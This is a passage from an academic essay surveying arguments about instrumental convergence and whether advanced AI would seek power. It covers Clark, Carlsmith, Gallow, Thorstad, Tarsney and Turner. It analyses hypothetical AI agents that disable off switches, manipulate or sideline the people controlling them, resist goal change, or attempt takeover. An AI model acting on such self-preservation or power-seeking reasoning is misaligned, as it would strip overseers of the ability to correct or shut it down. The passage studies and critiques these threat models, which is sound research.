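Even if the possibility of shutdown greatly lowers an agent's chance of success, the agent won't necessarily resist. Suppose the river agent could disable its off switch, but people would shut it down permanently if they caught it trying. If the chance of being caught is 30 per cent, trying raises the agent's chance of success from 48 to 56 per cent. If the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, trying lowers its chance of success to 40 per cent, so it does better by leaving the switch alone. In either case, it would prefer that nobody could stop it. Clark accepts that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

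Clark's argument also requires that the goal depend on the agent's own continued operation. If the river agent could secure the clean-up today by signing an unbreakable contract, shutting it down tomorrow would not threaten its goal. A further condition is that the agent must see no corrective value in human intervention. An agent that expects its overseers to catch a mistake that would poison the river may do better with a working off switch, even if it is certain about what it wants. Clark calls the claim, with all its conditions, "nearly analytic", meaning close to true by definition.

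This version therefore establishes less than Bostrom's thesis. It covers staying in operation and keeping one's goals, two of the five instrumental goals he proposes, but it doesn't show that an agent needs more money or computing power than it already has. But it avoids one of Gallow's doubts. Gallow concluded that an agent with randomly chosen desires is no more likely than not to promote its own survival. As Clark replies, a goal that takes fifty years of work is enough to give an agent a reason to survive.

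Clark also argues that good intentions wouldn't remove the incentive. An AI that wanted people to flourish for centuries could not serve that goal by killing them, but it might manipulate or sideline the few people who control its off switch, with little harm to everyone else's welfare. The argument fails if welfare includes living under an accountable government, because manipulating or sidelining the overseers would then harm the whole population. Still, a goal in the restricted class can be one that most people would endorse.

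### What a takeover would require

Step 1 predicts power-seeking from a kind of goal, while step 2 infers the kind of goal from an attempted takeover. Nearly all bank robbers want money, even though very few people who want money rob banks. Similarly, every AI that attempted a takeover could have a long-horizon goal even if only one in a hundred AIs with such goals ever attempted one.

The best reason to believe step 2 is that people would fight back. To stay in control, an AI would have to carry out a long series of actions, many of them useful only for what they made possible later, and keep adjusting them as people responded. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. The faulty grid controller could do serious harm too, but if it makes no effort to protect its position, its operators can switch it off and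 repair it. Carlsmith also suggests that short-sighted agents are more likely to give up power once they have finished with it.

There are exceptions. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real tasks require resources, so training might reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in its own right. Carlsmith mentions AI systems that value power for its own sake but sets them aside. An AI that wanted to hold power for the next hundred years would still have a long-horizon goal about the state of the world, so step 2 would be true of it, but instrumental convergence would not explain why it was dangerous. An AI that valued only the act of acquiring things would not have such a goal, because its goal would be about its own conduct, but it might still end up with a great deal of power. The "almost certainly" in step 2 rests partly on a guess that such agents will be rare.

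An AI might also seize power because somebody told it to. If a general orders an obedient system to overthrow a government, the system's final goal may be only to follow orders, while the general has the long-term ambition. Carlsmith's argument leaves this case out because he considers only power-seeking that the designers did not intend.

Step 3 follows if "the worry" is that an AI will deliberately take power for its own ends, but not if it is AI risk in general. Ngo and colleagues describe how companies and governments might gradually hand control to AI systems because it is efficient and their competitors are doing the same. People could lose power this way to systems that never tried to take it, including ones with short-term, harmless goals.

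### Restricted generalisations

Narrowing a claim in response to counterexamples is often good practice, though it can look like cheating. For example, a critic might answer the claim that firms cut costs by pointing to a family restaurant that keeps an old cook on the payroll out of loyalty. An economist might reply that the claim was about firms that maximise profit, and the restaurant isn't one. The reply is fair because we can find out what a firm is trying to do without looking at whether it cuts costs. We could ask how the owners pay the manager, or whether they would sell the business for a good price. We can also use the narrower claim to predict something new, such as how a profit-maximising haulage company will respond when fuel becomes more expensive.

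A restriction is circular if it picks out the exceptions by the very thing the claim is supposed to predict, as in "Firms cut costs, except for those that don't." The restricted claim about AI avoids this only if someone can tell what an agent's goal is about, and how far ahead it reaches, without first seeing whether the agent seeks power. We might offer it a small benefit now or a larger one in ten years, or test whether it minds who does a job as long as the job gets done. An agent with something to hide could answer dishonestly, which would make its goal harder to measure but wouldn't make the claim circular.

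The comparison also shows how much "other things being equal" matters. Profit is revenue minus costs, so lower costs mean higher profit if revenue stays the same. But cutting costs can also reduce revenue, which is why a firm that maximises profit won't sack its best salesperson to save a salary. Similarly, in Clark's formula, a lower chance of shutdown helps the agent if nothing else changes, but trying to lower it may set the agent back more than it helps.

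If only profit-maximising firms can be expected to cut costs, we must know that a firm maximises profit before we can predict that it will cut costs. Economists can argue that competition drives many of the other firms out of business. At step 4, defenders of the restricted claim need a comparable reason to think that AI systems will have long-horizon, outcome-directed goals.

### One capable system

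Step 2 is fairly secure and step 3 follows from it, so the argument depends mostly on steps 1 and 4. Step 4 requires only one system with a dangerous goal, which makes it easier to satisfy. If each separately trained system had an independent 1 per cent chance of acquiring such a goal, the chance that at least one of a hundred systems did would be 63 per cent. But real systems aren't independent, because developers use similar methods. A million copies of one model count as only one trial, because they all came from the same training. Harmless goals in some systems can't refute the claim that another will be dangerous, but if training reliably produces harmless goals, the claim is much less likely to be true.

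MIRI argues for step 4 more directly, holding that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". If so, anyone who builds an AI that can run a five-year project has already built an agent with a goal. This plausibly describes how the system would behave, but it doesn't settle what the system values for its own sake. A bookkeeper can keep a company's accounts in order for thirty years by caring, each month, that the month's figures balance. Carlsmith notes that short-sighted systems could do pieces of a long task, or even write the long-term plan, while people supervise the whole task. He also expects competition to push companies to automate more of that supervision.

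The strength of convergence needed in step 1 depends on how capable the system in step 4 is. Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, would have to lie and break into the payment system, and would then spend her life on the run. She could want the money quite badly and still decide to keep doing her job.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failing, and could probably find a route that didn't violate any scruples it had. Very weak convergence would then be enough, because the AI would only have to prefer ruling the world, even slightly, to its best alternative. For an AI that might well fail,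 step 1 has to be much stronger.

In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive advanced AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly concede that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to cause a catastrophe, as most states seek power without trying to wipe out their rivals. But they add that fear of retaliation partly restrains states, and that people may have no way to deter a far more powerful AI. They also suggest that the incentive to seek power could be stronger if people routinely frustrated AI systems' goals and kept destroying the systems to replace them with better models, because a system would then have more reason to protect itself.

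Other AI systems might also stop a dangerous one. Cappelen and colleagues consider a world with many superhuman AIs, some of which share human aims and could restrain the ones that don't. If the two groups bargained, people might keep a share of the world's resources roughly in proportion to the number of AIs on their side. This protection would fail if the groups fought instead, or if the hostile systems could destroy humanity before anyone stopped them. It would also be weaker if making an AI safe made it less capable. A single system with a dangerous goal is therefore enough to justify the worry only if neither people nor other AI systems can stop it.

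## The charge that the restriction assumes its conclusion

An agent that wants a river to be clean in fifty years will usually find money and influence useful. This is so obvious, even without a proof, that some critics suspect the restriction assumes its conclusion. If the restricted class is just the set of goals that power serves, then the claim that power is useful for those goals is true by definition.

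The charge conflates three objections. The first is that defenders define the class of goals by the behavior they want to predict. The second is that the restricted claim is true but leaves the hard part of the argument to another premise. The third is that the original thesis was impressive because it assumed nothing about an AI's goals, while the restricted claim assumes a good deal.

### Is the definition circular?

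The restricted claim isn't true by definition, because it can have counterexamples. Imagine an agent that wants the world in 2100 to be just as it would have been if nobody had ever switched the agent on. Its goal is about the state of the world and reaches far ahead, yet its best plan is to do nothing. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow describes an agent that wants to push a left-hand button as often as possible. Each push makes it want to push the right-hand button instead, and pushing that one restores the original goal. The agent does best by letting its goal change back and forth, since the only way to keep the goal fixed is never to act on it. If we assume that the agent cares how often the button goes down and not who pushes it, this is also a long-horizon goal about the state of the world, but the agent has no reason to keep its goal fixed, which is one of Bostrom's five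 instrumental goals.

The claim could still be circular, depending on how "long" is defined. Carlsmith counts a horizon as long if it gives the agent enough time to gain power and then use it. If a critic finds an agent with a ten-year horizon and no use for power, a defender might reply that ten years wasn't long enough. If that reply is always allowed, no evidence could count against the claim. To avoid this, the defender has to estimate beforehand how quickly such an agent could gain and use power, for example by renting a data centre and putting it to work. The estimate depends on the agent's abilities and surroundings, so the defender can make it without knowing whether the agent seeks power.

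Some definitions of "power" also make its usefulness trivial. Gallow points out that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then more power is useful by definition. But so are birthday candles, if getting them requires no sacrifice, and we don't expect superintelligent machines to acquire candles. This definition also gives no reason to think that an AI can gain power only if people lose it. Thorstad makes a similar objection to the POWER measure in Turner's theorems, which tracks how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals. Even an agent that wants only to save the whales would like to be well placed to do so. Carlsmith himself wrote, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition".

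Defenders can avoid circularity by naming the means: staying switched on, money, computing power, and control over the people who could intervene. Whether the river agent would gain from a second data centre is then a factual question, and the answer could be no. So restricting the claim to this class of goals is not circular, though any version that leaves "power" undefined is.

### The premise about AI goals

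The second objection, that the restricted claim moves the burden of proof elsewhere, is correct. Suppose 90 per cent of capable agents with long-horizon, outcome-directed goals would try to take power from people, and no other agents would. If training gives such goals to half of all capable systems, 45 per cent of all capable systems will try. If it gives them to one in a thousand, fewer than one in a thousand will. Convergence is equally strong in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which case we are in.

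Convergence also can't indirectly supply the missing premise that a system has a long-horizon goal. It might explain why a system that already had a fifty-year goal would protect it from change, but not how the system acquired that goal. An agent that cares only about the next ten minutes has no reason to adopt a goal that would take fifty years to achieve.

The objection doesn't make the restricted claim false or trivial. A doctor who knows that smoking causes lung cancer still has to find out how many people smoke, but she knows to ask her patients about it. Researchers can similarly use the restricted claim to decide which features of a system's goals to look for. Defenders make a mistake only if they answer the random-goals objection with the restricted claim and later call power-seeking the default for AI systems in general.

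### Arguing from ignorance

Bostrom's thesis seemed to need no premise about what AI systems want. As Tarsney presents it, we could predict some of an agent's instrumental goals while knowing nothing about its final ones, provided it chose its means sensibly. The prediction is worrying partly because developers can't easily check before release whether a system has the goals they intended. If seeking power would help achieve most possible goals, developers shouldn't be extremely confident that a new system won't seek it.

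We can't argue for the restricted claim from ignorance of an agent's goals, because we then wouldn't know how far ahead those goals reach. Tarsney considers this sort of loss a real drawback. He criticises the existing theorems for assuming too much, either about goals (an agent that adds up rewards over time) or about the environment. For example, a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumes a world divided into regions, with rules for how resources spent in them produce more resources. Tarsney argues that such results give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations.

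How much the restricted claim gives up depends on how much anyone could have inferred from ignorance in the first place. Gallow's paper is a careful attempt to work out how much can be inferred that way.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. A "world" is a complete way things might go, covering all of space and all of history, and Sia's desires assign each world a number for how well it satisfies them. Sia may prefer worlds in which it dies early or never existed. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that Sia has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. The draw meets three conditions:

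1. Every world has the same expected value.
2. The value of each world is as likely to lie a given distance above that average as the same distance below it.
3. The values are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes any other.

Gallow also lets each world include a record of what Sia chose. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might dislike interrupting the calculation to dismantle humanity, and a model that left out the agent's choices would rule out that preference in advance.

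Gallow proves that in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being Sia's favourite. None has more than a 50 per cent chance, because an option must beat both of the others to be the favourite, and it beats each of them only half the time. If the options are to shut down, to carry on working and to conquer the world, those limits apply to all three.

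Within the limits, some options do better than others. Suppose the value of each world follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let P(W) be the probability that an option leads to world W. Sia's expected utility for the option then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(P(W₁)² + P(W₂)² + …)

The expected value of an option that leads to one world for certain has a standard deviation of σ. If an option could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, the standard deviation is only σ/2, because an average of four random values is seldom extreme. Suppose Sia has one option of the first kind and two of the second. The certain option is the best of the three about 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others is the best about 30 per cent of the time. The certain option is also the most likely to be the worst. This bias toward choices that leave less to chance is the first that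 Gallow finds.

The other two biases appear when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose one of ten prizes is offered each day, and Sia can take it or wait for the next day's. Under the same bell-curve assumption, Sia will wait on the first day nine times out of ten, since its favourite is probably one of the other nine. Gallow shows that this bias toward having more choices later exists whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or decides afresh each day, though the size of the effect may differ in more complex cases.

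The last bias is toward Sia keeping its desires. Suppose Sia will choose between outcomes a and b, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly pick a. If it changes them, it ends up in the world where its desires have changed and it gets a. If it keeps them, it gets the better of two worlds, one with a and one with b, in which its desires are unchanged. When the values it assigns to these three worlds all follow the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times out of three. Gallow doesn't claim that this holds in every decision, but thinks the mechanism is general enough to apply to many.

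### From biases to power

None of the three biases is a bias toward power, and Gallow doubts that they combine to produce one. If Sia improved its own mind, it would probably leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what a cleverer version of itself would choose. A plan to get rid of humanity might depend on how people fought back, which is hard to predict. A future without people might also offer Sia fewer decisions, since other agents tend to force decisions on us.

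An option can leave an agent more choices later and still make it less likely to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same two options again. All else equal, a Sia that commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because so many plans begin with playing. The example is rather contrived, since an agent that takes the safe option survives but has nothing further to decide. Death usually ends an agent's choices, and a bias towards having more choices would then favour staying alive. But Gallow is right that the link to survival depends on the situation and doesn't follow from rationality alone.

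Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence would acquire money and technology because doing so would cost it very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that the costs are low for Sia means assuming something about what Sia wants. An observer who claims to know nothing about Sia's desires isn't entitled to that assumption, or to a similar one about the benefits. Predicting that Sia will seek power therefore requires further assumptions, because the appeal of power depends on how its benefits compare with its costs.

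Gallow also warns that a bias toward a choice need not make that choice likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say 500,000,000. He concludes that the biases give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best, and that we need empirical work on what desires AI systems will have, if they have any.

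### Random desires and river agents

The third condition on Sia's desires, independence, makes them very unlike the goals in the restricted class. If two worlds differ only in which of two forms an agent signed in 2031, the river agent values them equally, provided the river ends up equally clean, whereas Sia's values for the two worlds are unrelated to each other. Drawing desires at random this way would practically never produce an agent that cares only about the river.

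Gallow's worlds record Sia's choices, so Sia's desires resemble the goals over action-observation histories in Turner's pixel world, where the tendency to survive disappeared. Gallow still finds a bias toward having more choices later because, as in chess, some moves leave more moves available than others. His results are therefore no evidence against convergence among long-horizon, outcome-directed goals.

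An exchange in the comments on an early draft of Gallow's paper illustrates the difference. A commenter described a world of a thousand numbers, which an agent adjusts over a million steps. The agent can start by improving its technology, which makes its later adjustments more powerful, and the commenter expected most randomly chosen goals to favour doing so. Gallow replied that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. He added that technology creates two opposing biases, because it opens up more plans but makes their results less predictable, and that he had no idea which would be stronger. The commenter accepted the point about complete plans, but answered that nearly all of the best plans might still begin with better technology, in which case we could predict the agent's first move without being able to predict its whole plan. To remove both biases, the commenter made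 the world fully predictable and kept the number of available actions the same, so that technology only made each adjustment ten times larger.

If the values of different histories were independent, technology would now have no advantage, because equal numbers of histories would follow each first move. The commenter's example works because it draws the agent's goal from a Gaussian process, a way of generating random functions that normally gives similar values to similar inputs. Small adjustments lead to similar histories, which are about equally good, while large ones lead to some much better and some much worse histories. The goal also concerns the world's condition over a million steps, regardless of what the agent did to produce it. The commenter therefore restored convergence by randomly choosing a long-horizon goal about outcomes, which supports the restricted claim, not the general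 one.

Other readers of the draft also objected that a real agent would value similar worlds similarly. One of them argued that the only non-arbitrary way to choose goals at random is to draw them from the distribution that actual training procedures produce.

Thorstad draws a more general lesson under the heading "Nothing from nothing". He thinks Gallow's work casts doubt on many people's view that the argument from power-seeking needs few substantive assumptions about AI systems. He lists several assumptions he thinks it needs, including ones about a system's architecture, its capacity to learn values and its training environment.

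The restricted claim is less general, but the inference it gives up was much weaker than it looked. It also makes one of the missing assumptions explicit, so critics can examine it. Clark likewise gives up generality for an explicit assumption in the argument about shutdown, citing convergence only as a sign that such cases are typical.

### Is the danger in the plans?

Some researchers have tried to avoid assumptions about goals altogether. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that the danger lies in the sequences of actions that push the world into a state that is very hard to reach, not in something murky about "agents". He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with probabilities that depend on length, and knowing only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat of technology, such as a fast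 computer emulation of a human brain. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The writer Zack M. Davis later expressed a similar idea, calling instrumental convergence a fact about reality rather than about AI psychology.

If this is right, nobody needs to show that AI systems will have far-reaching goals of their own. It would be enough that people ask them for difficult things.

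Turner replied in January 2026 that the argument confuses two claims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents would do similar things under most goals, even very different ones. Bensinger claims that nearly all the plans that would achieve one particular difficult goal are dangerous, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". This could be true of brain emulation even if hardly any other goal gave an agent a reason to seek power.

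Turner also argued that both claims depend on AI psychology, meaning anything that affects how a system works out what to do next. Circumstances limit a system's options, but its psychology determines which one it picks. If a hallway has apples behind one door and bananas behind another, and both doors lock after use, nobody there can have both fruits within the next minute, whatever their character. But suppose a thousand plans would produce the emulation and 990 of them are lethal. A system that picks at random will pick a lethal plan 99 per cent of the time. Given the same plans, a system that reliably discards any that would hurt people will never pick a lethal one.

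The best safe plan may be less likely to succeed than the best plan of any kind, and Turner calls the difference the alignment tax. If the safe plan has a 70 per cent chance of success and the best plan has 90, the tax is 20 percentage points. The size of the tax depends on the world, while a system's willingness to accept it depends on the system. Turner accepts that some tasks, such as torturing everyone forever, have no safe solution, and that the danger in those cases comes from the task itself. Neither Bensinger nor Davis was arguing about tasks like that.

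Bensinger's thought experiment also contains something that chooses plans by their outcome, though it is well hidden. The procedure draws plans at random and keeps any that produces the emulation, no matter what else happens. It behaves like an agent that has one goal about the world, will use any means to reach it, and has a horizon as long as the project takes. The thought experiment therefore assumes the restricted class rather than deriving it.

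Turner's argument also has a limit, which a commenter illustrated with a box of gas. Someone who slides a partition into the box won't trap all the gas on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles would allow it. That explanation holds even though a very fast device could in principle track the particles and let them through in only one direction. Similarly, "most successful plans are lethal" might be a good first explanation of why AI projects go wrong, even though a system could in principle sort the plans. The commenter wasn't sure that the two cases are alike. One reason to doubt it is that hardly anyone fits such a device to a box of gas, whereas AI developers do try to train their systems to reject harmful plans.

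Turner allows that people who share Bensinger's worry could conjecture that training a system hard for success will, by default, produce one that selects dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are dangerous. That would be an empirical claim about training. If someone instead argues that companies will prefer systems that put success first because they are more profitable, Turner adds, the argument is about economic competition and, again, about how systems trade safety against success.

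### Are simple goals more likely to be about outcomes?

A commenter under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* suggested that a better model of training would be a random draw from all the simple network configurations that score well. A preference for simplicity might be another way for training to arrive at the restricted class. In the pixel world with four pixels, a goal about the final image needs at most sixteen numbers, while an arbitrary goal over action-observation histories needs a separate number for each of 4⁵⁰ histories. If training favours goals with short descriptions, it will almost never produce a goal that needs such a long list, and perhaps most of the remaining goals are about outcomes.

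Shah tried to make an argument of this kind precise after a reader asked whether Turner's results would still hold if simpler goals were more probable. For every goal that gives an agent no reason to survive, there are many permuted variants that do. Shah reasoned that each variant can be described by giving the original goal and then the permutation, which adds only a little length. Each variant would therefore be nearly as probable as the original, and together they would be far more probable.

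A commenter pointed out that the description must also specify which of the N variants it means, which takes about log₂N bits. Each extra bit halves a goal's probability. With 1,024 variants, the label takes ten bits, so each variant has 1/1,024 of the original's probability and all of them together are only as probable as the original. Shah accepted this and made the weaker claim that power-seeking goals are at worst slightly less probable than the others. The commenter then pointed out that a program for finding the right swaps has to contain a description of the whole environment. Even for a very simple environment, that would take far more than 100 bits, so the guarantee would be very weak, like the one from Turner's theorem about short descriptions. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still expected something similar to hold in practice.

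As with the action log, Turner pointed out that goals about actions can be simple too. One such goal assigns 1 to any history in which the agent takes a certain action at a certain step, and 0 to the rest. "Flip pixel 1 first" is as short as "flip pixel 2 first", so a preference for short descriptions gives no general reason to expect survival from agents with goals of this type. The preference excludes the gigantic lists but leaves both brief rules of conduct and brief descriptions of outcomes.

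Which kind of goal is shorter to describe depends on the language used. In an earlier discussion between Turner and Richard Ngo, another commenter imagined a robot that wants only to be innocent. Its goal would be very hard to define by listing good and bad consequences, but in a language that includes sins it takes one line, as zero minus the badness of the sins committed. Translating between languages can add or remove a fixed number of bits. This matters a great deal for short goals, because a difference of twenty bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million.

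Turner thought at the time that if simpler goals are more likely, power-seeking goals might have most of the probability. Ngo suggested that neural networks might instead be very good at learning to follow rules and very bad at learning to pursue consequences. The length of a goal's description in English or computer code can't settle which view is right, because the relevant measure of simplicity is how easily training can build the goal into a network.

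## How strong convergence is inside the restricted class

Suppose an agent does want a certain river to be clean in fifty years. Power would probably help, but it is a further question whether the agent will seek power, and how much. To the claims about goals and about agents that he finds in Bostrom's definition, Thorstad adds a third, about degree. Each is harder to establish than the one before:

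1. *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad's own attitude to money illustrates the gaps. He hopes to receive his salary every month, so he pursues money to some extent, but he wouldn't rob a bank. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and most people would find the idea unappealing even if they expected to succeed. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Thorstad finds that many writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization and then assume or argue that it implies Goal Pursuit. Even Goal Pursuit doesn't specify how much power an agent will seek.

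### What holds an agent back

Defenders of the restricted claim can reply that the bank robbery example works only because Thorstad has other values. An agent that cared only about the river would have no scruples about fairness or the rule of law. It would rob the bank if the money was likely to help the river more than getting caught would harm it. For such an agent, Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization once we account for any harm the pursuit itself does to the goal.

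Thorstad can therefore ask why anyone should expect an AI with so few other values. A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes two ways in which an agent's values could be bad enough to be dangerous. It might place far too little disvalue on people losing power, or it might disvalue this but value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. An agent with a long-horizon goal about the world could have either problem, but it need not have one.

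*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an agent values only the states of different regions of the world. In their simplest example, each region contains the same number of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy whenever it permanently scrambles a 1, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If the region where people live has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 3, moving one bit's worth of energy from the first to the second raises the weighted total by 2 at every later step. The agent will keep doing this until it runs out of 1s to scramble or 0s to turn into 1s.

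Thorstad isn't surprised that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and compares this to how he grinds up coffee beans every morning. He adds that the designers could give the human region the largest weight, and resources would then flow into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had partly answered this by pointing out that the agent would fill even a favoured region with 1s, whatever its inhabitants wanted. So in this model the agent interferes almost everywhere, but the harm to people depends on how well its goal for their region matches what they want.

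The third claim also depends on what counts as disempowering people. Thorstad borrows three meanings from the philosopher Adam Bales: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or people lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A river agent that secretly ran one country's environment ministry would hold illegitimate power, but most people's lives would go on much as before.

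### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney gives the most general mathematical account of how an agent's goals lead it to seek power. His agent moves through a decision tree, choosing the branch at some forks and taking a random one at others, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Its utility depends only on that outcome and isn't discounted for the time taken to reach it. Tarsney wanted to assume as little as possible about goals, but this setup already assumes that the agent cares only about final outcomes, however far along the tree they are.

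A strategy fixes what the agent will do at every choice it faces. Each strategy produces a lottery, a list of probabilities for the final outcomes. Tarsney identifies the agent's power at any point with the set of lotteries it could produce from there. One position clearly gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. The agent can't do worse there, and under some utility functions it will do better. An agent with randomly generated goals is therefore more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one.

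He gets a much stronger result when the larger set surrounds the smaller one, so that the probabilities in any lottery in the smaller set can be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the larger set. Every expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes then prefers the larger set. To prove this, he takes the best lottery in the smaller set and moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. This produces a better lottery that is still in the larger set.

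The random-goals objection doesn't apply to this theorem, because the theorem covers every goal of the relevant kind, not just most of them. The theorem also implies that the agent would accept some risk to gain the extra power. In the earlier example, lobbying straight away gave a 60 per cent chance of a clean river, and raising money first gave a 75 per cent chance. If raising money also carried a separate risk p of ruining the project, the agent would still raise the money as long as (1 − p) × 0.75 was more than 0.60, which is true when p is below 20 per cent.

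Tarsney applies these results to some of the usual convergent goals. Survival normally gives an agent more power, because a destroyed agent can produce only one lottery, and a surviving agent could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing. Information also gives more power, since an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't. Tarsney is more hesitant about money and computing power, because they would have to help with every possible end. Even the case for survival is somewhat idealised, since an AI whose mere presence frightened other countries into an arms race couldn't reproduce the effects of its own shutdown by doing nothing.

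The main weakness is that nearly every real choice closes off something that another would have left open. Tarsney therefore tries a looser comparison, in which one position gives more power than another if its lotteries would include all of the other's after a relabelling of the outcomes. This is too loose. Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels A and B, going down offers everything that going up does, plus an extra lottery. But the agent will go up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, so with random goals it is equally likely to go either way. Tarsney recovers a definite tendency toward power by requiring the relabelled set to lie strictly inside the larger one.

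### Ruling an outcome out or making it likelier

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence, illustrated here with ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. The expected utilities for two very different agents are as follows.

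| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.917 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.111 | 0.25 |

Tarsney calls the first agent easy to please and the second hard to please. Both could belong to the restricted class, and they could even care about the same river in the same year. The first might want only that the river isn't completely dead, while the second might accept only the state it was in before people arrived. Knowing that both goals concern a distant outcome doesn't tell us which agent would prefer the power to block outcomes and which would prefer the power to bring them about.

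A numerical score for power doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers measuring power by finding the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes, then averaging those probabilities. In the example, the average is about 0.58 for boosting an outcome and 0.56 for ruling one out, so boosting counts as more powerful. Yet the agent that is easy to please turns it down. To predict such choices, we need to know how the agent's utilities are spread across the outcomes. If it regards half of them as good and half as bad, for example, it will mainly want to get one of the good ones.

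The two agents agree if one option offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no expected-utility maximiser could do better. The ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent could make its favourite outcome 99 per cent likely, with the other 1 per cent spread evenly over the rest, but would end up with its worst outcome if its bid for this power failed. If its alternative was to boost one outcome, the agent that is hard to please would accept a risk of failure of up to about 75 per cent, while the one that is easy to please would accept only about 8 per cent. If the easy-to-please agent could already rule out the one outcome it dislikes, it wouldn't make the bid, because it would have nothing to gain.

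Tarsney concludes that convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. It may be of little use for predicting the behavior of systems in a world of many rivals like the present one, where even the most powerful people never come close to such control. In such a world, seeking power is dangerous and rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

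An AI can also gain power without everyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. A river agent and a chemical company are closer to that case than to the pizza order.

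### Dreamland

Turner's theorems count states, and Thorstad constructs a case where counting gives a strange answer. He takes the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state and replaces the shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in a single step, but it can never leave. Its only activity there is harmless and internal, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of every future available in either room, so the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

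Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most AI systems would choose Dreamland, but then the danger could easily be fixed by telling the systems about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, and would value them accordingly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply. But if the agent would treat a million such states much as it treats one shutdown state, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

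For the river agent, the second reply is clearly right. Suppose the river has a 20 per cent chance of being clean without the agent's help and a 60 per cent chance with it. The chance is 20 per cent in every Dreamland state, because nothing the agent does there affects the river, so adding more states wouldn't make Dreamland more attractive. Any agent whose goal concerns only the outside world has no reason to enter Dreamland, unless it expects that its involvement in the outside world would make things worse.

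A defender who gives this answer about Dreamland must give up counting states in other cases too. The agent also has no reason to seek a thousand extra rooms that have no bearing on the river. Only its ability to change the river's prospects matters, which fits Tarsney's measure of power if we list only outcomes that differ in ways relevant to the goal. But we need to know something about the goal to make that list.

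Thorstad's easy fix also works only if nothing outside can disturb Dreamland. A real Dreamland would run on computers that somebody could unplug. An agent that wanted to count sheep for a thousand years might find Dreamland very appealing, but it would have good reason to secure the electricity supply before going in.

### Goals that can be satisfied

If the river agent already has a 99 per cent chance of a clean river, total control over the world could add only one percentage point, so it would reject any plan that carried more than a 1 per cent risk of leaving the river dirty for good. Bostrom's worry about endless recounting still applies, because the agent would take the extra point if it could do so without risk to the river.

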